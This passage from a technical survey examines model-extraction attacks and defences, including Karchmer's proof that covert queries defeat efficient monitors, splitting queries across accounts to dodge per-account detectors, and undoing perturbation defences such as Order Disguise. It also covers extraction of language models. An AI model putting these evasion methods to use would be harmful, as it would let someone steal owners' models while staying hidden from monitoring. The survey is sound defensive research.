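|Pr[T outputs 1 on the inputs and their noisy answers] − Pr[T outputs 1 on the inputs and coin flips]| is negligible

The subexponential version of the assumption is stronger because it also covers tests that run for much longer than polynomial time, such as 2^(n^c) steps for some fixed c between 0 and 1. Blum and colleagues call their algorithm slightly subexponential, but it doesn't contradict this assumption, because its exponent grows like n/log n, which eventually exceeds n^c for any such c. Nobody has proved either version.

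An attacker who can choose the inputs has a much easier task. In the method Ozer and Yun describe, the attacker sends a random input, then sends it again with one feature flipped. Without noise, the two answers differ exactly when the secret list marks that feature. If one answer in ten is wrong, the comparison is still right 82% of the time. With 1,000 features, taking a majority vote over 41 such pairs for each feature recovers the whole list with a probability above 97%. This takes 82,000 queries, which would cost $8.20 at Amazon's 2016 price.

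The attack saves only computing time, since a number of random examples proportional to n is enough to identify the list. Ozer and Yun define model stealing as making a copy with far fewer queries than training from scratch would need. Taken literally, their definition excludes this attack, and it would have to count computing time as well to cover it.

A monitor that rejects near-duplicate inputs would stop this attack, because the attacker's pairs differ in only one feature. It would almost never reject queries from a customer who sends random inputs, since two random inputs with 1,000 features differ in about 500 of them. To be sound, though, the monitor would also have to stop every other efficient attack.

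### Learning in front of an observer

Canetti and Karchmer had already asked whether someone can learn a function from queries without revealing it to an observer who reads every query and answer. One of their examples is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test compounds but doesn't want the laboratory to sell the findings to a competitor. As far as they knew, every earlier algorithm for learning from queries revealed the function to such an observer.

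They define covert learning by two conditions. The learner must produce a good copy with probability at least 1 − δ, and the observer must gain nothing beyond some random examples. They use a simulator to state the condition on the observer, comparing two situations:

- **Real:** The learner queries f, and the observer receives the full list of queries and answers.
- **Simulated:** An efficient simulator receives random examples of f but can't query it. It writes a list of queries and answers of the same length, and the observer receives that list.

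The learning is covert if no efficient observer can tell the real list from the simulated one with more than a negligible advantage. Giving the simulator nothing, which Canetti and Karchmer considered, would make the definition too strict, because the observer always sees the answers to the learner's queries.

In model extraction, the learner is the attacker and the observer is the owner's monitor. The definition accounts for the owner's knowledge of the model by letting the observer choose f, so the two lists must look alike even to someone who knows the model completely.

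Covert learning defeats monitoring because its definition rules out any efficient test that distinguishes the learner's real list of queries from the simulated one. An efficient test that identified the learner's queries would also distinguish the two lists.

If a class is easy to learn from random examples, covert learning is trivial, because the learner can send random inputs. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Covert Quantum Learning* that meaningful covert learning in this model always depends on a hardness assumption. Assuming that LPN is subexponentially hard, Canetti and Karchmer constructed a covert learner for every function computable by a polynomial-size decision tree, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. Their result applies when the inputs are uniformly random. Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm also learns such trees from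 queries, but an observer can learn the tree by watching it.

### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer used covert learning to show a limit on defences. If learning parity with noise (LPN) is subexponentially hard, no efficient observational defence for a model computable by a polynomial-size decision tree can be sound and also satisfy a basic form of completeness.

With the formulas above, the reasoning takes four steps:

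1. Suppose the monitor accepts honest customers, who send uniformly random inputs, with probability at least 0.99.
2. For decision trees, the simulator's list consists of random examples, so the monitor accepts that list just as often.
3. If the monitor accepted the covert attacker noticeably less often, it would be an efficient test that tells the real list from the simulated one. No such test exists, so it accepts the attacker with a probability of about 0.99 or more.
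4. The attacker can choose δ = 0.05 and so gets a good copy at least 95% of the time. The attacker therefore escapes detection and gets a good copy at least about 94% of the time.

Soundness with β = 0.05 would have allowed this at most 5% of the time.

By the same reasoning, a monitor's detection rate for covert attackers is about the same as its false alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of these honest customers catches about 1% of covert attackers, and to catch half the attackers it would have to reject half the customers. Raising PRADA's threshold caught one more attack but caused more false alarms. Against a covert attacker, raising it would never lift the detection rate noticeably above the false alarm rate.

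Monitors face a similar trade-off in a related problem, where the attacker sends many slightly different queries to find an input that makes the model give a wrong output. Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of monitors and tested their theory on several data sets.

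Karchmer's attacker can choose all the queries in advance without knowing which monitor the owner uses. Keeping the monitor secret therefore doesn't help the owner. A better statistical test wouldn't help either, as long as it runs in polynomial time.

### Realistic inputs

The covert learner for decision trees works with uniformly random inputs, in which each yes/no feature is set by a fair coin toss. Real loan applications don't follow this distribution. Suppose one feature records whether the applicant is under 25, and another whether they have had the same job for 30 years. A quarter of uniformly random applications would have yes for both, but no real application would. The lender could stop the covert attacker without affecting real brokers by rejecting any customer who sends such applications. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns monitors that accept uniformly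 random inputs.

Karchmer extended covert learning to inputs whose features are still independent but can each have their own probability, subject to a technical condition called "concise". For example, 70% of applicants might own a car and 5% a boat. The extension covers only juntas, which are functions that ignore all but a few of their features, and not all polynomial-size trees. The number of features that matter can grow only like the logarithm of n, the total number of features. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about ten.

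Neither result covers features that depend on each other, as age and years in a job do. A covert learner for realistic applications might exist, but someone would have to construct it. Anand and colleagues write that few new covert learning algorithms have appeared since 2021, possibly because the definition is so demanding.

The theorem is also about what happens as the number of features grows. If the lender used a decision tree with 20 yes/no features, it would get no guarantee from LPN, because a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible secret lists. But monitoring wouldn't protect a small tree with 20 features anyway, because the tree is easy to learn from ordinary applications.

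### Decision trees and neural networks

How much a monitor can do depends on how hard the model is to copy from ordinary inputs and from chosen ones.

| Model | Copying from ordinary inputs | Copying from chosen inputs | What monitoring can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's logistic regression | Easy | Easy | Nothing, since an honest broker already has enough answers |
| Polynomial-size decision trees with uniformly random inputs | Thought to be hard | Easy | No efficient monitor is complete and sound, if LPN is subexponentially hard |
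| Neural networks that contain a pseudorandom function | Hard | Hard | The model is safe without it |

The theorem depends on the function a model computes, not on how the owner stores the model. A neural network that computes a small decision tree is therefore just as vulnerable as the tree. The theorem does not cover other networks. Some of them might be hard to copy from ordinary inputs and easy to copy from chosen ones, without having a covert learner. A complete and sound monitor for these networks remains possible.

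In practice, attackers on neural networks often don't need to disguise their queries. Shafran and colleagues' attacker made a good copy of a model by sending it half of the owner's training photographs, and a monitor would have found nothing unusual in them. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, found the same problem with large language models. Their attacker already knew part of the model and solved equations for the rest. The attack also worked with ordinary text, so its queries looked like legitimate use.

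For such models, the conflict between completeness and soundness doesn't depend on LPN or any other unproved assumption. If honest customers may send enough ordinary inputs to make a good copy, an attacker may send them too. The theorem shows that monitoring also fails for some models where ordinary inputs are not enough.

### Accounts, prices and altered answers

Karchmer's definition concerns defences that analyse queries, but a model's owner may have other information. For example, the lender could check licences and serve only licensed brokers. A covert attacker without a licence would then get no answers, however innocent the queries looked.

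A cap on queries can also work where statistical tests fail. Suppose honest brokers never need more than 50 answers a week, and the covert attacker needs 100,000. A cap of 50 a week is complete, and an attacker with a single account would need 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. The theorem guarantees only that the attacker needs polynomially many queries, so an owner can't use it to work out how low to set the cap. With a fixed price per query, the covert attacker likewise pays the same rate as anyone else.

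Some services might make a customer's computer solve harder puzzles when the customer's queries seem to reveal more about the model. If the service computes the difficulty efficiently from the queries, a covert attacker will face puzzles about as hard as those for an honest customer who sends random inputs. Otherwise, the service could use the difficulty of the puzzles to tell the two apart.

Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) studies a learner who divides queries among k servers, at most k − 1 of which share what they see. These servers must learn no more about the function than they could from random examples. The paper's algorithm works for functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, meaning weighted sums of a few parities. If we replace the servers with accounts, the result applies to a monitor that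 can link all but one of the attacker's accounts. Against a monitor that links every account, the attacker can still use the original covert learner, at least for small trees and uniformly random inputs.

Altering answers is harder to analyse. A service that alters answers only for suspicious customers can't single out a covert attacker. If it gives everyone some wrong answers at random, extraction takes only modestly more queries, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed for linear classifiers. The service could instead choose which answers to alter, with the aim of making the copy inaccurate.

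Canetti and Karchmer's version of covert learning for this case is called covert verifiable learning. The observer may change any answer, but the learner has some random examples with answers known to be correct. If the learner notices that the observer has tampered with the answers, it may give up. The probability that the learner accepts the answers and ends up with a bad copy must be at most δ. They proved that this is possible for the same decision trees under the same assumption, provided that the observer doesn't see the correct examples in advance.

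The owner can therefore still prevent copying by altering answers, which may force the attacker to give up. However, the owner can't reliably alter only the answers that the attacker learns from, because those queries look the same as ordinary random inputs. The attacker also needs a source of correct examples, which for the lender could be decisions that a broker received before the lender started altering its answers.

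### Choosing which requirement to weaken

Completeness and soundness can conflict, even though each seems like a minimal requirement for an owner to set. Experiments alone would not have shown this, because a monitor that misses an attack may just need a better test. To prove that every efficient monitor fails for some models, Karchmer first had to define what a monitor is and what it must achieve.

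The theorem does not rule out weaker requirements, but some of them are also impossible to meet. For example, an owner might accept that customers can learn whatever they could from random examples, and require the monitor only to prevent them from learning more. No monitor can do this for decision trees that are hard to learn from random examples. The covert attacker's queries look random to the monitor, but the attacker knows how they were made and can use the answers to build a copy that it could not have built from random examples.

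The owner could also define honest customers more narrowly, as the lender does when it rejects impossible applications. But some honest customers send strange inputs. If 2% of genuine applications look impossible, perhaps because of typing errors, a broker who sends 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, so a monitor that rejected customers after a single strange application would be far from complete. The monitor would have to tolerate a few, and a proof of soundness would then have to show that an attacker couldn't learn too much from them.

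Columbia University's *COMS E6261* (2026), a graduate course on cryptography and AI, held a session on model stealing in March that asked students, "How should one define security of a successful defense?" For an observational defence, the definition has to include a distribution of honest inputs, because the same monitor can be complete for real loan applications and reject nearly everyone who sends random ones.

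## Definitions by remaining error, leaked information and cost

A monitor either serves a customer or turns them away, so Karchmer could define a good one by how often it makes each kind of mistake. Most other defences serve everyone and make copying the model harder. To compare these defences, researchers have tried measuring the difficulty by the error that remains in the copy, the information the answers leak, and the attacker's costs.

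### The error left in the copy

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) measure how wrong the best copy still is after n queries. The owner's model f* comes from a known class F, and a defence M adds a perturbation to each answer. The attacker picks a query strategy and a learning algorithm from a stated collection and ends up with a copy g. The privacy level of M is

PL(M) = min over attacks of max over f* in F of the average loss between f* and g

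For models that return scores, the loss is usually the squared difference. If a defence has a privacy level of 0.01, for every attack in the collection there is a model in F that the attack copies with a mean squared error of at least 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1.

A defence that returned pure noise would have an excellent privacy level, so Wang and colleagues also measure utility loss, the average loss between the true answers and the ones an honest customer receives. They compare defences only at equal utility loss, as statisticians compare two tests at the same rate of false alarms. Suppose one defence has a utility loss of 0.01 and a privacy level of 0.02, while another has a utility loss of 0.04 and a privacy level of 0.05. Ranking them requires strengthening the first or weakening the second until their utility losses match.

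### Independent noise and smooth models

By this measure, independent random noise protects little. Wang and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers that return labels, the error from n random queries shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whether the service returns the model's labels unchanged or flips each one at random with any fixed probability below one half.

The owner seems better protected when the attacker knows less about the model. Suppose the attacker knows only that the model is smooth, meaning that the difference between two inputs' scores is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. A nearest-neighbour attack predicts a new application's score by averaging the scores of the most similar applications it has already sent. If the service adds independent noise of a fixed size, the attack's mean squared error after n queries shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)),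 where d is the number of features. Wang and colleagues prove that no other learning algorithm or way of choosing queries has a better rate for this class of models.

With 20 features, the exponent is −1/11, so halving the error takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as many queries. An attacker who has sent 1,000 queries needs about two million to halve the error and about 4.2 billion to halve it again. At Amazon's 2016 price, 4.2 billion queries would cost about $420,000.

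The noise adds very little to this. Without it, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/20), so halving the error still takes up to 1,024 times as many queries. The noise doubles that factor, and the rest comes from assuming that the attacker knows only that the model is smooth. The lender's model is also smooth, but an attacker who knows it is a logistic regression can copy it from 21 exact answers.

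Correlated noise can do better, because averaging many answers cancels less of it. Suppose the correlation between two perturbations k queries apart falls as k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. The attacker's error after n random queries then gains a term proportional to n^(−γ). With 20 features, this slows the attacker only if γ is below 1/11. At γ = 0.05, halving the error would eventually take 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many queries.

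### Perturbations designed for one attack

Wang and colleagues get their best results from perturbations that depend on the queries. Their defence, Order Disguise, targets an attacker who fits polynomials of increasing degree and picks one with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises a high degree. The service computes a polynomial of some false degree k from the attacker's queries and adds it to the answers. One part of this polynomial makes the criterion select degree k, and the other makes the attacker's fitted polynomial inaccurate on new inputs.

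Wang and colleagues prove that the copy's error can exceed the utility loss by a factor that grows without limit. For normally distributed inputs, the factor grows at least as fast as (ln n)². In a simulation, the owner's model was (2x − 1)² and the attacker sent between 20 and 500 queries. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy. Order Disguise was the only tested defence that left the copy with a larger error than it imposed on honest customers.

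However, the theorem covers only attackers who fit polynomials in this way. The recipe for the perturbation uses the queries, the false degree and the permitted utility loss, but never the model. An attacker who knows the recipe can therefore work out the shape of the perturbation, e_k(x), for each possible k, and fit

answer = a + bx + cx² + s · e_k(x)

This has only four unknowns, and with a few dozen queries the fit is exact only for the right k. If k is higher than the model's own degree, the attacker recovers a, b and c and has a perfect copy. The simulation had at most seven degrees to try. Order Disguise has no secret key, so its privacy level would be zero if the collection of attacks included this one.

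### A hard model that belongs to someone else

The privacy level takes the worst case over models after the attacker has chosen an attack. A privacy guarantee can therefore hold because of a model other than the owner's, as the hardness theorems can.

For example, Wang and colleagues consider linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and a defence that moves the boundary by a constant. They prove that the privacy level is on the order of the utility loss, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to choose a classifier from this class.

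A hypothetical lender looks only at income and debt, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its true rule is to approve applicants whose income is at least a · debt. To protect a, it instead uses a more generous rule and approves those whose income is at least a · debt − 0.1. If a = 1, this changes the decision for 9.5% of applicants. But the attacker can locate the shifted line, slide it back until it passes through the origin, and obtain the true rule exactly.

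If a = 0.1, the true rule declines 5% of applicants but the shifted rule approves everyone, so the attacker sees only approvals and can't tell this lender from one with a = 0.05. A worst-case theorem can hold because of lenders like this one, even though the lender with a = 1 gets no protection.

Shrinking the class F to the owner's own model f* makes the privacy level over all attacks zero, because one possible attack is to ignore the answers and output f*. Wang and colleagues used a class with one model in their simulations, for computational reasons, but they also fixed the attack. The numbers they report as privacy levels are therefore the errors of particular attacks on particular models.

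### The adversary–benignity curve

*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) plots protection against service quality on an adversary–benignity curve. The horizontal axis shows how closely the service's answers match the true model, and the vertical axis shows how closely the copy matches it. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the owner wants points below the 45-degree line, where customers get better answers than the copy would give.

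In one example, the service's labels were correct 86% of the time and the copy's were correct 92% of the time, because the attacker had averaged out some of the service's errors. In a second example, the service was correct 98% of the time and the copy 90%. These results don't show which defence is better, because the second attacker sent an unbalanced set of queries.

Xian and colleagues also describe a defence that makes the copy's average error equal to the service's. The service tosses a coin for every answer in a region that contains a share 2ε of the inputs, so its average error is ε. Suppose the class contains a second model that gives the opposite answer to the service's model everywhere in this region and the same answer everywhere else. Both models fit the data equally well, so an attacker who minimises the error has to guess between them, and the copy's average error is also ε.

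The average doesn't show how much the error varies between attackers. With ε = 0.05, half of them get a perfect copy and the other half get one that is wrong on 10% of inputs. The privacy level is also an average, so it can hide the same kind of variation. An attacker who knew one true answer from inside the region could also tell which model was right.

The coin has to be fair as well. Xian and colleagues give an earlier defence as a real-world example, but in its own experiments that defence flipped labels near the boundary with a probability of 0.48. At that rate, about 1,700 answers from the region are enough to pick the right model of the two with 95% probability.

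*MISLEADER* combines the two utilities into a single score, which is the service's agreement with the true model minus λ times the copy's agreement with it. The owner chooses λ, so owners who choose different values can rank the same two defences in opposite orders.

### Services that return decisions

*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, October 2026) bounds both the harm to customers and the error of the attacker's copy of the model, for services that return a decision based on hidden predictions. In one example, a video service predicts how likely a user is to click on each of five types of video, then recommends the best mix. The attacker sees only the recommendation. This seems to protect the model, because many different predictions lead to the same recommendation.

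Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, if the permitted decisions meet certain conditions, the recommendations still determine a linear prediction model up to a positive factor. They therefore measure the copy's error as the angle between its predictions and the original's. A classifier that returns only labels is a special case of their setting.

Elmachtoub and colleagues' defence acts only when a prediction lies within an angle ε of a point where the best decision changes. The service may then return a neighbouring decision, and it stores the choice so that an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query. The average harm to customers is at most proportional to ε. They also prove a minimum average error for attackers who treat every answer as the true best decision.

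That minimum can't exceed ε, because the defence changes nothing outside that angle. In one experiment, ε was 0.0015 radians, less than a tenth of a degree. The attacks tested did have larger errors with the defence than without it, even after 3,000 queries. Attackers who take the defence into account are left to future work.

### Counting bits

An error bound for one set of attacks may not hold for other attacks. An information-theoretic bound can avoid this problem, because no attacker can learn more from the answers than the answers contain.

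Suppose the lender stores its 20 weights and its intercept as 32-bit numbers, which take up 672 bits in total. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so if every combination of values is possible, no attacker can be sure of recovering all 21 numbers from fewer than 672 decisions. Many queries reveal less than one bit. If the lender approves 90% of random applications, each decision carries 0.47 bits on average. An exact score can carry 32 bits or more, which is consistent with 21 scores being enough.

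But an attacker rarely needs every bit. To match the lender's decisions on 99% of applicants, the attacker needs to know each of the model's 20 numbers to roughly one part in a hundred. That takes about 6.6 bits per number, or 133 bits in total. Capping queries at 500, fewer than the 672 needed for exact recovery, would prevent an exact copy but might still give an attacker enough answers to make a very good one.

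Decisions never reveal the common scale of the weights. If the scale accounts for about 32 of the 672 bits, roughly 5% of the model remains unknown after any number of queries, but the copy can still make every decision correctly.

Measuring leaked information in bits can also overstate the danger. After a few queries, a pseudorandom function's outputs contain enough information to determine its key, but no attacker can feasibly compute the key from them.

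### Hiding the scores behind the labels

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) define protection by how much information a service's altered probabilities reveal about the true ones. If Y is the true probabilities on the attacker's queries and Ŷ is the probabilities that the service returns, the mutual information I(Y; Ŷ) is the amount by which seeing Ŷ reduces the uncertainty about Y. The defence minimises I(Y; Ŷ) while changing the probabilities in each answer by at most ε in total and keeping the most likely label the same.

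Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method and tries to reconstruct the true probabilities before training. For N queries and C classes, they prove that any reconstruction satisfies

average squared error ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y | Ŷ) / NC)

where h(Y | Ŷ) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Ŷ. The bound holds for every method of reconstruction and any amount of computing. It concerns the scores on the queried inputs, however, and gives no minimum for the errors in the copy's decisions.

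The stronger version of the defence, ModelGuard-S, keeps a list of representative answers for each label. When a query arrives, the service returns the first answer on the list that is within ε of the true one. If no answer is that close, it returns the true answer and adds it to the list. Different applicants therefore receive identical scores, and the attacker can't tell which true scores produced them.

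Suppose the lender uses this method with ε = 1. The first approved applicant receives an exact score, and every later approved applicant receives that same score. The same happens with declined applicants. If the lender keeps a separate list for each account, an attacker with 11 accounts can get 22 exact scores and needs only 21. The exact scores also make the theorem's bound useless for the full set of answers, because when one value is known exactly, this measure of uncertainty falls to minus infinity and the bound falls to zero. The owner could still apply the bound to the remaining answers.

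In experiments on photographs of objects in 256 categories, the original model was 85.67% accurate. The best copy reached 83.00% with no defence, 75.17% with ModelGuard-S, and 75.81% when the service returned only labels. The attack that reached 75.81% used only labels, which ModelGuard-S never changes, so it would work equally well against ModelGuard-S. The benefit of ModelGuard-S is that honest customers get more accurate probabilities.

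A simpler version, ModelGuard-W, assumes that the attacker uses the answers roughly as received. It limited an attacker who did so to 56.02%. A stronger attacker reached 80.83% by simulating the defence on many possible true answers and averaging those that would have produced the observed answer.

### Context in a language model's scores

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to services that return a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Write X for the text so far, Y for the correct next token, and Z for the scores. The quantity they want to reduce is the conditional mutual information

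I(X; Z | Y)

which measures how much the scores reveal about the text beyond what the correct token already reveals. Many texts continue with "the", for example, but the scores of the other candidates differ from text to text, and a student model learns from those differences. Ye and colleagues tried to reduce the same quantity in image classifiers.

The defence multiplies the scores by a matrix. Fang and colleagues prove that this never increases the conditional mutual information, but any invertible matrix, including the identity, leaves it unchanged. Their matrix is the identity plus a small correction, and a matrix of this form is almost always invertible. An attacker who learned the matrix could then undo the multiplication.

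They also can't calculate how much information the text and the scores share for a large language model, so they train the matrix on a substitute, the direction in which the scores push a student model during training. With the trained matrix, the altered scores pushed the student at about 101 degrees to the original direction. The experiments therefore test whether this misdirection works against student models that train directly on the altered scores.

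On the MATH benchmark, the defence lowered the original model's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%. A student with 3 billion parameters reached 50.8% with the ordinary scores and 44.0% with the altered ones. The attacker also had correct solutions, and training on those alone gave 49.4%, so an attacker who noticed the damage could ignore the scores and lose only 1.4 points compared with an undefended service.

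### A running total for each customer

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a running estimate of how much each customer has learned. The service places every query on a two-dimensional map where inputs of the same class lie close together. Each query covers a small circle on the map, and queries near the centre of a class count for more. When the circles cover too large a share of a class, the service returns answers designed to push the training of a copied model in the wrong direction.

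On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced a copy trained directly on the answers to 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. An attacker who used only the labels reached 81.17%, and one who first tried to reconstruct the true probabilities reached 84.24%. With no defence, the best copy reached 87.42%. The defence also lowered the service's own accuracy from 92.74% to 90.01%.

Chen and colleagues offer a formula for the number of honest answers that the service can safely give:

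(1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

Here ε is the error the owner wants the copy to have, and δ is a probability of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula caps the number of answers at 184. The cap doesn't depend on the model, so it is the same for a large neural network as for the lender's model with its 21 unknowns. The formula is the standard one for how many random examples are enough to estimate the error of one fixed model to within ε. It doesn't show that an attacker needs that many to build a copy.

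### Making the attacker's computer work

An owner can also leave the answers unchanged but require more computation to get them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense in which the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The computer has to find an ending for a given string so that a scrambling function called a hash turns the whole string into a number that starts with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, while the service can check the solution with a single calculation.

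The service sets k using a measure from differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal about any one training record. The owner trains between 50 and 250 separate models on parts of the training data and tallies their predictions for each query. If nearly all the models agree, the answer reveals little about any particular record and the query gets a low score, while disagreement gives it a high one. The service adds up each customer's scores and subtracts what an honest customer would have accumulated after the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows in proportion to 1.0075^x, so a difference of 100 roughly doubles the time and a difference of 1,000 multiplies it by about 1,760.

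Dziedzic and colleagues report these times for CIFAR-10:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with ordinary photographs (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker with photographs from another data set (KnockoffNets) | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 86,185 seconds | 87.8% |
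| Attacker with invented images | 20 million | 322,000 seconds | 2,950,000 seconds | 87.2% |

The puzzles slowed the KnockoffNets attacker by a factor of 174, but they slowed the most successful attacker by only 24%, about as much as they slowed the honest customer. The most successful attacker sent ordinary photographs and made better use of the answers by also training on unlabeled photographs. The meter responds to inputs that the owner's models disagree about, so it can't detect an attacker who learns a great deal from ordinary inputs.

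A large factor can also mean a small bill. The KnockoffNets attacker had to wait about 24 hours. At an invented price of five cents per hour of computing, the puzzles would have added $1.20 to the cost of the attack. Dziedzic and colleagues note that an attacker can give different puzzles to different machines, which can also shorten the wait.

Extra accounts weaken the defence further, because puzzle difficulty grows exponentially with the gap. An attacker who accumulates a gap of 1,000 on one account faces puzzles that take 1,760 times as long as at the start. If the same gap is spread evenly over ten accounts, no puzzle takes much more than twice as long as at the start. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the work required for each query separately to prevent this, but they leave the idea to future work.

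The expected number of attempts per puzzle follows from the design of the hash, so an owner can calculate the expected computation for a given sequence of queries. The hash design does not determine how many queries a copy requires. Dziedzic and colleagues measured that number for eight known attacks and some adaptive ones, and a better attack would lower it.

### Copying compared with building

An owner could also define security by comparing the cost of copying with the cost of building:

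R = (cost of the cheapest copy) / (cost of building an equally good model without the service)

A model with R of at least 1 is not worth copying. If R is 0.05, copying saves 95% of the cost.

The denominator is easy to get wrong, as the $10 copy of Wang and colleagues' hate-speech detector shows. They assume that a human label costs one cent, which puts the owner's cost above $1,000. Using that cost as the denominator would give a ratio of about 0.01, or 0.05 for an attacker who had only sentences from a different collection and spent about $50. But a query also costs one cent, so the attacker could have spent the same $10 on human labels for 1,000 sentences and trained on those. Unless training on the detector's scores produced a better copy than training on those labels would have, R for a model of that quality was close to 1.

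Wang and colleagues' theorems give a rough value of R for smooth models. Suppose an attacker with 20 features can either query an undefended service or collect noisy real-world examples, such as the outcomes of loans. To reach a mean squared error of ε, the attacker needs on the order of ε^(−10) answers or ε^(−11) examples. If an answer and an example cost the same, and we ignore constants, R is about ε, so at ε = 0.1 copying costs about a tenth as much as collecting data. The owner could raise R to about 1 by adding independent noise to the answers, as large as the noise in the real examples, but each answer would then be as unreliable as a single loan outcome.

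Falling prices can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose building a model costs $1 million in computing, while copying it costs $10,000 in queries and $40,000 in computing.

| Change in prices | Cost of building | Cost of copying | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 0.05 |
| Computing costs a tenth as much | $100,000 | $14,000 | 0.14 |
| Queries cost a tenth as much | $1,000,000 | $41,000 | 0.041 |
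| Both cost a tenth as much | $100,000 | $5,000 | 0.05 |

When computing becomes cheaper, R nearly triples and the model looks safer, even though the attack costs less than a third of what it did. When both prices fall together, R stays the same, but many more people can afford the attack. An owner worried about rivals with large budgets may care most about R, since those rivals could also build a model themselves, but an owner worried about spammers needs to know what the attack costs in dollars.

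Puzzles delay attackers less as computers get faster. Each time the attacker's machines double in speed, the owner has to add another zero to keep the delay the same, and an honest customer with an old computer waits twice as long.

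## A complete definition, tested clause by clause

Remaining error, leaked bits and the resources needed to copy the model each measure one aspect of a defence. To compare two defences, an owner has to fix the other aspects as well. The game below does this by combining parts from different papers. Neither it nor any other definition has become a standard. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes the defender's aim as keeping the model accurate while making any copy less useful, but it doesn't specify how much less useful, or compared with what.

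### The game

1. The challenger draws training data from a stated source, runs the owner's training procedure on it to get a model f, and generates any secret key the defence needs.
2. The attacker receives full descriptions of the training procedure and the defence, but not the training data, f or the key. They also receive a stated stock R of inputs, labels and public models.
3. The attacker queries the service through a stated interface, using up to K accounts. All the accounts together may send at most Q queries with at most D distinct inputs, and the attacker may compute for at most time T.
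4. The attacker outputs a copy g.
5. The challenger scores f and g on fresh inputs from a stated distribution. The attacker wins if g scores at most δ below f.

The score can be task accuracy or fidelity. Under fidelity, f scores 100% because it always agrees with itself, so δ = 0.01 means the copy must agree with f on 99% of inputs.

The baseline is an attacker B who has the same R and T but no access to the service:

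Adv(A) = Pr[A wins] − max over B of Pr[B wins]

The defence is secure if Adv(A) ≤ ε for every attacker A within the limits, and if the service also keeps a promise to honest customers. For a customer who sends m inputs drawn from a distribution H of honest requests, the promise is

Pr[the customer gets all m answers, with an average error of at most u] ≥ 1 − α

Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by Q, D and the interface. The promise to customers combines Karchmer's completeness with a limit on utility loss.

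*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published game, which concerns language models that run on customers' own devices. A protected part of the device keeps the secrets and passes the heavy calculations, with scrambled weights, to an ordinary graphics chip that the attacker can watch. The attacker knows the scrambling method and the public model the owner started from. They can observe a limited number of scrambled versions and have a limited amount of labelled data. They win if their copy's accuracy is at most δ below the original's. The game has no baseline and sets no limit on how often an attacker may win. Zhou and colleagues point out that they define a successful attack without claiming that any scheme prevents one.

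### Removing one clause at a time

Without the promise to honest customers, the lender could return a random number for every application and still meet the definition. An attacker could generate such numbers without querying the lender, so the advantage would be zero for any budget. The promise also has to cover everything that customers pay for. If u measured only the final answers, Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces would pass, even though they kept those answers but lost nearly all the working.

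If Q applied to each account separately, the lender could meet the definition by allowing 20 queries per account, but an attacker with two accounts could still copy the model. Dai and Dong's honeypot has a similar weakness, because its detector accumulates evidence of an attack within each session. The defence lowered the agreement between copy and original by 8.2 points when all the queries came in one session, but by only 5.1 when the same queries were split over two sessions and 2.5 when they were split over ten.

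The attacker must also know the defence. Suppose the lender secretly returns random scores for the all-zero application and for applications with a single 1. This defeats the simplest form of the 21-query attack, but an attacker who knows about the filter will send 21 ordinary-looking applications instead. A definition that covers every attacker already includes this one, so the filter can pass only if attackers must choose their method before the owner chooses the filter, as in Dai and Dong's game.

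*ADS-C* (2026), which adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers, considers what an attacker who knows the defence could learn. The defence guarantees the true top label, so the attacker can trust every label. The attacker also knows that the service leaves its answers unchanged when the leading classes are nearly tied, and those answers reveal the most about how the model separates classes. *ADS-C* therefore offers two optional variants that weaken the guarantee slightly to make the attacker less certain. The game would count only the uncertainty that remains when the attacker also knows about the variant.

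Without a baseline, some owners would fail through no fault of their defence. If a company trains its spam filter on public data, a rival can train an equally accurate one and win without sending a query. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' game, if the owner's extra training improved the public model by less than δ, an attacker could win by handing back the public model unchanged, however good the scrambling was. In their experiments, they do compare their copies with what an attacker could achieve through ordinary queries. Their improved scrambling brought the copies down to that level on average, although they tested it only against an attack designed for older schemes.

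The definition needs the random draw of the model in step 1. If it named one fixed model, B could have that model built in and win without any queries, so the advantage would be zero for every service, including an unprotected one. If it only required attacks to fail on some model in a class, an owner could pass because the class contained a pseudorandom function, even though nobody sells that function.

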